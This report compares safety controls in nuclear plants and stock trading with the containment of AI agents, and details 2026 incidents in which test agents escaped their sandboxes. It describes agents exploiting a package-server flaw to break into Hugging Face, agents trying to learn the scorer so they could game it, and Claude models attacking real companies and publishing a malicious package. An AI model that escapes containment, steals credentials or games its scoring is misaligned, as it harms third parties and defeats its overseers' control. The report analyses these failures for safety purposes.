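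Common-cause failures can result from design errors, poor maintenance procedures and environmental conditions such as fire or debris. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that environmental failures are two to three times as likely as failures in general to affect more than one component. They also report that recorded common-cause failures at US plants fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but leaves analysts with fewer events from which to estimate the risk. When the NRC examines a fault at a plant, it often finds that an increased chance of common-cause failure is a substantial part of the danger.

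### Should AI companies learn from nuclear safety?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear energy is the closest industrial parallel to advanced AI, because in both a failure could cause more damage than ordinary compensation could cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends defence in depth for AI but doubts that it would be enough by itself. It also suggests borrowing the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer must show that its product is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers in safety assurance, welcomes the interest in safety cases but finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted them.

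In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, because recklessness by one can push others to follow. He thinks they could learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its oversight and expanded a programme that now stations at least two inspectors at each plant, so the American experience doesn't show that self-regulation would be enough without a regulator.

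Critics reply that the technologies are too different. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) is mainly about weapons, but one of its points also applies to containment. Moving nuclear equipment is difficult and conspicuous, whereas people can copy a model freely once a company releases it for download. A containment building can surround all the fuel in a reactor, but a sandbox has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including non-proliferation agreements. She concludes that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

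The principle of independent layers seems to carry over well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they are perfectly correlated, the rate is still one in ten. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques' weaknesses overlap. They did not study sandboxes or network restrictions, which can also share weaknesses. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the need for independent controls after its test agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

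Failure rates are harder to apply to AI, because nuclear analysts have decades of failure records while AI developers have few comparable data on how often their layers fail together. An agent can also test the layers many more times than an ordinary accident does. If two layers failed together once in 925 attempts, an agent that made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting past both. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but an agent can change its approach.

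A reactor accident also obeys known physics. The amounts of fuel and water are fixed, so engineers can calculate a peak pressure, build the containment to withstand it and test the building. Nobody can calculate an equivalent limit for an AI system, because there is no agreed measure of the strain a model puts on a sandbox, and developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Fukushima weakens this contrast somewhat, because even with well-understood physics, the plant's protection depended on an estimate of the largest tsunami, and the real one was more than twice as high.

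Even so, the nuclear engineers had a stated limit that others could have challenged and revised. They can test a building at half its peak pressure because they know the peak and have measured how leakage changes with pressure. AI developers can test a sandbox against current models, but they have no comparable way to tell from the result whether it will hold a more capable one.

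## Limits on automated trading

Stock markets are a closer comparison with AI agents because their regulators place limits on software. Trading programs send orders faster than anyone can review them, and no firm can predict how its program will interact with everyone else's. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny.

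In US markets, each broker must check the orders it sends to an exchange, and the exchanges stop all trading if prices fall too far in a day.

### Who controls the limit

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. Other investors, such as hedge funds, trade through a broker under its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every order. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers' programs send orders to an exchange without going through the broker's systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, worried that such brokers might not know what customers were trading in their name. Some brokers had only their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

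The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Brokers must check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's concern was that a customer in charge of the checks "in effect, would be policing itself". A broker may use another company's checking software, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The broker has a strong reason to set the limits carefully because it bears the immediate financial risk of its customers' orders.

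The one exception is that a broker may assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The first broker cannot hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund has a credit limit of $1 million with its broker and trades on five exchanges. The broker divides the limit into $200,000 for each exchange, an arrangement the SEC allows. The fund's program now sends an order to buy 5,000 shares at $30, worth $150,000, to an exchange where it already has $80,000 of orders waiting. Following the text of the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, the broker's system might proceed like this:

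1. It confirms that the broker has authorised the account, that the fund may trade this stock and that the order meets any other rules that apply before trading, such as a halt in the stock.
2. It looks for errors by comparing the price with the current quote and the size with a preset maximum. This would catch someone who meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but typed 2 shares at $2,000. It also looks for signs that the order duplicates an earlier one.
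3. It adds the new order to those already waiting. The total is $230,000, so the system rejects the order, even if the fund has used none of its credit on the other four exchanges.

The broker counts orders when the customer enters them, because a fast program could build up a very large exposure before the broker learned which orders had led to trades. But some strategies involve cancelling most orders, so the SEC lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to be filled. If a reliable model showed that only half of the fund's orders by value led to trades, the exposure would be $115,000 and the order could go through. The broker must keep checking that the model is accurate.

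When an order leads to a trade, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital

All of these requirements had been in force for eight months when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost control of one of its programs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes SMARS, the program that routed Knight's orders to exchanges. SMARS split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once that order was filled.

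The router still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

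On 1 August, seven servers handled the new type of order correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after customers' requests were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in another 74. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

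Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

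The SEC found that Knight lacked two of the main controls the rule required. The first was an adequate check for erroneous orders as they left the router. Knight had such checks at earlier stages, but the fault arose after them, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had a price cap, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

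The second missing control was a firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically stop new orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Over the 45 minutes, Knight took on an average of about $2.5 million in unwanted positions per second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have been triggered almost at once. Knight relied on people watching a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

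Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks accidentally traded on test data, and it fixed only that problem. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC announced in October 2013 that this was the first enforcement action under the rule.

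The SEC's market access rule puts limits on customers' trading under the broker's control, but this separation did not help in Knight's case because Knight owned both the faulty program and the controls on it. The rule also covers a broker's own systems, but it does not require anyone outside the firm to check those systems' orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC could not stop Knight's router that morning and could only punish the firm afterwards.

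### Market-wide circuit breakers

Even if every broker keeps within its limits, the market can collapse when many of them sell at once. For this reason, US exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt all trading in shares and share options when a market index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. The first version followed the crash of October 1987. The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advice from large trading firms.

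| Adopted | Approximate thresholds | What happened before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12% and 19% | The Dow fell 22.6% in one day |
| 1997 | 5.4% and 8.5% | The index had risen, so thresholds fixed in points had become smaller percentages |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | A fall of about 7% closed the market early, which most people thought unnecessary |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The Flash Crash, at about 9%, did not trigger a halt |

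The current thresholds apply to the S&P 500, a broader index of about 500 companies. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The index dropped 7% below the previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and the 2021 study. When AI stocks tumbled in November 2026, the index fell by about half that much, as Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*.

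In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7%, enough to trigger a trading halt, on four days within two weeks. On 16 March, it crossed that threshold one second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges' systems promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, had to halt trading manually. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded.

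The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and although the index fell further on all four days, its decline never reached 13%. This suggests the halts helped, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them, and the exchanges were judging their own mechanism.

Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so bring it about. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely, and their analysis of market data supported the model. They found that the overall effect on investors' welfare could be negative or positive.

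Evidence from actual halts is mixed on whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as prices near a threshold. China's circuit breakers stopped trading four times in early January 2016, and a US advisory committee later saw some evidence that selling there had intensified as prices approached the 7% threshold. It wanted the first US threshold raised to 10%. But WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB study also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, based partly on the fact that prices settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. It lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% threshold, where traders have more reason to rush because a halt lasts for the rest of the day instead of 15 minutes.

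The choice of trigger may also matter. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, found that halts cause less extra volatility when the trigger is how sharply prices fluctuate instead of how far they have fallen.

Trading halts do not remove the cause of a fall in prices. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, drops by 8% or 15%, and closes the market when it drops by 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index triggered at least eight halts in the first seven months of 2026, by the count in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), compared with six in all previous years. Investors used the pauses to reconsider, and on some days they kept selling when trading resumed.

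### Why an AI agent's actions are harder to cap

Some of these methods would work for AI agents with little change. A company that lets an agent buy supplies can cap the agent's total spending and count each payment towards the cap when the agent requests it, before the money leaves. The company can also prevent both the agent and the employee using it from changing the cap, since the employee may be tempted to raise it to finish a job. Permission checks can enforce other limits in the same way, if software can recognise the forbidden actions.

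A broker can calculate the value of an order to buy shares from its quantity and price. The possible loss generally grows with that value, so a cap on the total keeps losses within a range the broker can afford. Harmful actions by an AI agent are harder to recognise, because the harm often depends on what the action means. The same command can delete a temporary file or a hospital's only copy of a patient's records. An agent limited to ten emails an hour can still reveal a password in one of them. Lampson's cap on the rate of a leak has the same weakness when the secret is short.

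When the SEC proposed that brokers block duplicate orders, some firms objected that duplicates are hard to define, since a customer may send two identical orders on purpose. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers take each customer's usual trading pattern into account. It did not require brokers to detect fraud and manipulation before a trade. In a wash sale, one form of manipulation, a trader secretly takes both sides of a transaction to make a stock look more actively traded. Each order can have an ordinary price and size, so staff have to look for the pattern afterwards.

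Checking afterwards is less useful for AI agents than for trading because many of the agents' actions are hard to undo. Exchanges can cancel some trades, and in March 2020 they nullified about 5,000 options trades that had arrived after trading halts began, but a company cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record that an agent has sent to someone.

Developers can still cap quantities that roughly track harm, such as the number of records an agent reads or the number of outside computers it contacts. A low cap on records would stop an agent from copying a whole database, but not from choosing the most sensitive entry. When the harm depends on what an action means, a person or another AI model can review each action before it happens. People are too slow to review everything a fast agent does, while a model can keep up but is far too complex for the complete testing that Anderson required.

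A general halt on AI systems would be even harder to automate, because no index tracks the harm they are doing at a given moment the way the S&P 500 tracks stock prices. Some bills would give governments the power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but officials would have to decide when to do so from incident reports and test results, which may arrive long after the damage has begun.

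## The OpenAI test agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Unlike a faulty trading program, which can do harm only through the orders it sends, these agents could try to break into any system they found a way to reach.

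OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account. Hugging Face published its own findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI asked the two organisations to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI is therefore the main source for what happened inside the company in the weeks before and after.

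### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To solve a task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this to learn how dangerous a model could be and which safeguards it needs before release.

OpenAI releases its models with classifiers, programs that detect and block high-risk hacking. It ran ExploitGym without them because they would have blocked much of the work and lowered the score. The models were also less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks, according to OpenAI's first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

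This reasoning does not justify the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors in much of its training and internal coding work. They check an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI did not run these monitors on the July tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitor that only reads the reasoning and alerts staff does not lower an agent's score, so OpenAI could have used one without distorting the results. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default.

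### The package server

Each agent worked in its own container, and separate network controls blocked direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, which usually comes from public libraries online. OpenAI therefore ran a package server inside its research network, using a commercial product called Artifactory. The server downloaded software from the public libraries, kept copies and supplied them to the agents. It was a necessary opening in the boundary, because it was connected to the internet and the agents could send it requests.

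The agents got out by exploiting a zero-day in that server.

Many sandboxes relied on the same server, so a single flaw in it could compromise all of them, which is called a common-cause failure. The server also connected agents that OpenAI intended to keep apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which summarises METR's findings.

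Artifactory is a general-purpose product for distributing software, far from the small, fully testable mechanism that Anderson called for. Agents found several previously unknown flaws in it within a few weeks.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
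| Late May | Reached the internet from training runs that did not allow it | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which stopped working | Responders found signs of a break-in and took the server offline |
| 7 July | Returned to work on the tests | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and fixed the flaws it knew about |
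| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
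| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The first warning came during ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get online through the package server and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. An internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and some of the messages between agents, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance.

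On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents working on ExploitGym. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Because the agents' task was hacking, signs of an attack may have looked less alarming than they would have elsewhere.

Responders found the break-in on 5 July because the agents had sent the server so much traffic that it failed. OpenAI quickly took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the server's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. But it then restarted the tests with a rebuilt server that the agents could still reach and that was still connected to the internet. The agents found another way out within about a day. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its 2011 trading loss.

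Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines.

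On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led the company to its own agents. That activity had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but while investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved online and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

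In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team discovered the agents' attack on OpenAI, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems about six days earlier. As at Pirbright, people outside the organisation that ran the containment were the first to detect the escape.

Even after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the agents moved faster than the people responding. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

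### The damage

The agents found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process uploaded datasets. They also took full control of at least one production machine, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private collections of source code.

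Customers were mostly unaffected. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, and its published software was clean.

The agents also used four accounts on other online services. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

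The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experimental program that spread beyond its author's control.

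### Impossible tasks

Some of ExploitGym's tasks may have no solution, as its creators had warned. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. The agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the others and take part in the attack.

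Training had probably made this worse. Some training tasks were impossible by accident, because a file was missing or a tool did not work. Agents sometimes completed them by breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and the training process rewarded the result. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the hacking.

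*Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that investigators agree the agents belonged to OpenAI but disagree about why they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents already knew how to produce the flags without doing the tasks properly. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those flags. OpenAI also found that most agents already had the right flag but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

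Hugging Face was not part of the test, and the agents became interested in it partly because they had a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would mark their work. It is hard for a designer to predict a target chosen for such a reason, and a list of likely targets might easily have left Hugging Face out. A limit on all outbound access would not depend on predicting what an agent might attack.

Some agents refused to take part. In their reasoning, they described the attack as unethical or outside the task, and a few tried to stop others. But about 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research, and each refusal stopped only the agent that refused.

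### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attack systems outside their assigned task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. The product instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The research tests had used much shorter, generic instructions.

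The result suggests that it is worth giving agents explicit limits even in a test of dangerous abilities. Telling an agent to leave other companies' systems alone doesn't necessarily make it worse at attacking its target program, so OpenAI could probably have given that instruction and still measured the agent's skill.

But a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents are running. If it had applied evenly to the 700 that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. That might have been too few to succeed, since the agents relied on one another's discoveries. However, a single agent found the 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials that the others then used. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recommends keeping shared services out of test sandboxes, because a rule against using them failed.

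OpenAI also tested its monitoring on records of the incident. It found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate system, which reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging but probably make the monitoring look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had improved its techniques after the incident with this kind of behaviour in mind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

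### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, temporarily cut off all outbound access from the sandboxes, and blocked the agents' access to the package server, which it later removed from the environment. It shut down the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

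The lasting changes cover the boundary, the monitoring and the people who respond:

- High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another system, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific work. They run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, which they should not be able to alter.
- Chain-of-thought monitors must run on all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack, uses tools.
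- After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.
- New rules specify who must hear about misbehaving agents, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of looking for ever riskier ways to finish it.

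The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of 27 June most directly. Responders could let the run continue that day because nothing had persuaded them that it was dangerous, whereas under the new rule they would have to show that the alert was a false alarm. On 19 July, the agents read the stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause within 30 minutes would have prevented that. The rule may still be too slow to stop faster agents.

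The network changes should matter more, because they work even if no one notices an attack. OpenAI plans to use its models to test the new controls continually, since an ordinary software update may open a gap in a boundary that holds today.

### A badly built sandbox?

Several security specialists blame OpenAI's engineering more than its models' abilities. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, by the security engineer Horatau (2026), calls the incident a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Horatau notes that browser makers have long assumed attackers will eventually break their sandboxes, and so add further layers and monitoring to limit the damage.

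Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the agents did not need access to such a server. He said they could have asked a person or another agent outside the sandbox for the software and received it in a read-only folder. For high-security tests, he recommended a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked on nuclear plants and later as a contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that nuclear operators often air-gap their critical systems, whereas OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed.

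Others doubt that better engineering will be enough. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, and the package server's maker did not know about the flaws that the agents exploited. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one at this level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for AI legislation, favours stronger containment but also wants to prepare in case even the best practices fail. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tried to patch the holes models had escaped through, but could not anticipate everything a creative AI might do.

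The speed of the second escape is good evidence for this view. OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents were on the internet again. It would be hard to contain agents that find flaws this quickly by fixing the flaws one at a time. The agents also got into Hugging Face's production systems, which a different company had built and defended. According to The Next Web, however, researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline considered the techniques old and noisy, and thought that a capable human team would have used the same ones. The agents' main advantage may have been the number of things they could try.

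OpenAI also had reason to expect an escape attempt. In March 2026, researchers published a benchmark that measures how well models can break out of containers. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had escaped a sandbox during testing and emailed a researcher. On 1 July, an OpenAI engineer warned in a public talk that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it was running on. He recommended microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines.

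OpenAI's later report shows that more than one layer of containment failed, although the package server provided the way to the internet. It weakens The Stack's conclusion, drawn from that talk and OpenAI's early statements, that the sandbox was sound and only the package server was at fault. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine in which their sandbox ran. The network controls still blocked the second agent until it got around them through the package server. OpenAI did not make microVMs compulsory for all work in this environment until 20 July.

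The first reading fits this incident better. Engineers already knew how to supply software without a live connection, which would have closed the route the agents took, and OpenAI removed the server soon after it understood what had happened. The second reading is right on the narrower point that a sandbox can pass a leading developer's own checks and still fail against models that find unknown flaws. OpenAI did not use an air-gapped test environment, so it is unknown how well one would hold the same models.

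Stricter isolation can make testing slower. If people have to approve and copy every piece of software, tests take longer and some become impractical. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, because some research needed web pages or software packages. That balance may have been reasonable for an agent editing spreadsheets, but OpenAI used the same environment to test how well its models could break into software.

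## Test environments left open to the internet in 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face. In several other tests in 2026, AI models reached real companies without breaking out of anything, because the internet connection was on. The developers believed it was off and had told the models so.

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have got online. It found its first cases, three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

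### How the connection stayed open

All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models for several developers. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, here by breaking into another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew until the July review.

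Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for security tests. Such tests typically allow internet access, and each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

Nothing enforced the prompt's sentence about the internet. The sentence was also weak as a stated limit, because it described the environment without forbidding anything, and nothing else in the prompt restricted where the model could look for the flag. The models had been through safety training but, as in OpenAI's tests, ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany released products. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

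### What the models did when their targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had unknowingly given the company a name that matched a real website's address. In four separate runs, the model failed to solve the exercise as intended, came across the real company and attacked it. It extracted login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this. In two runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

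Claude Mythos 5 found a document instructing the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Early in its reasoning, it noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Opening the necessary accounts took most of the session, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package, apparently all scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the database of the company that ran it.

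The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched elsewhere, decided that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet, and broke into one company's systems. When it later recognised that the company was real, it declared the target out of scope and stopped.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work because of another configuration error, and seven later attempts also failed. In the meantime, it broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, the model almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise.

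Anthropic had missed this case in July because its search, which relied on AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as serious.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of that attack only from its own review. Anthropic did not learn of the January intrusion for about seven months. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents within days, but these victims could not have served as a backup means of detection.

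### Mistaken or reckless?

Anthropic initially said the models had made an understandable mistake, because they had been told they were in a simulation, such exercises often include realistic details, and their task was to attack a target. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

In its 9 September assessment, Anthropic revised this view, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

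Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the original record, often after editing the input it had just received, and counted how often its next actions changed.

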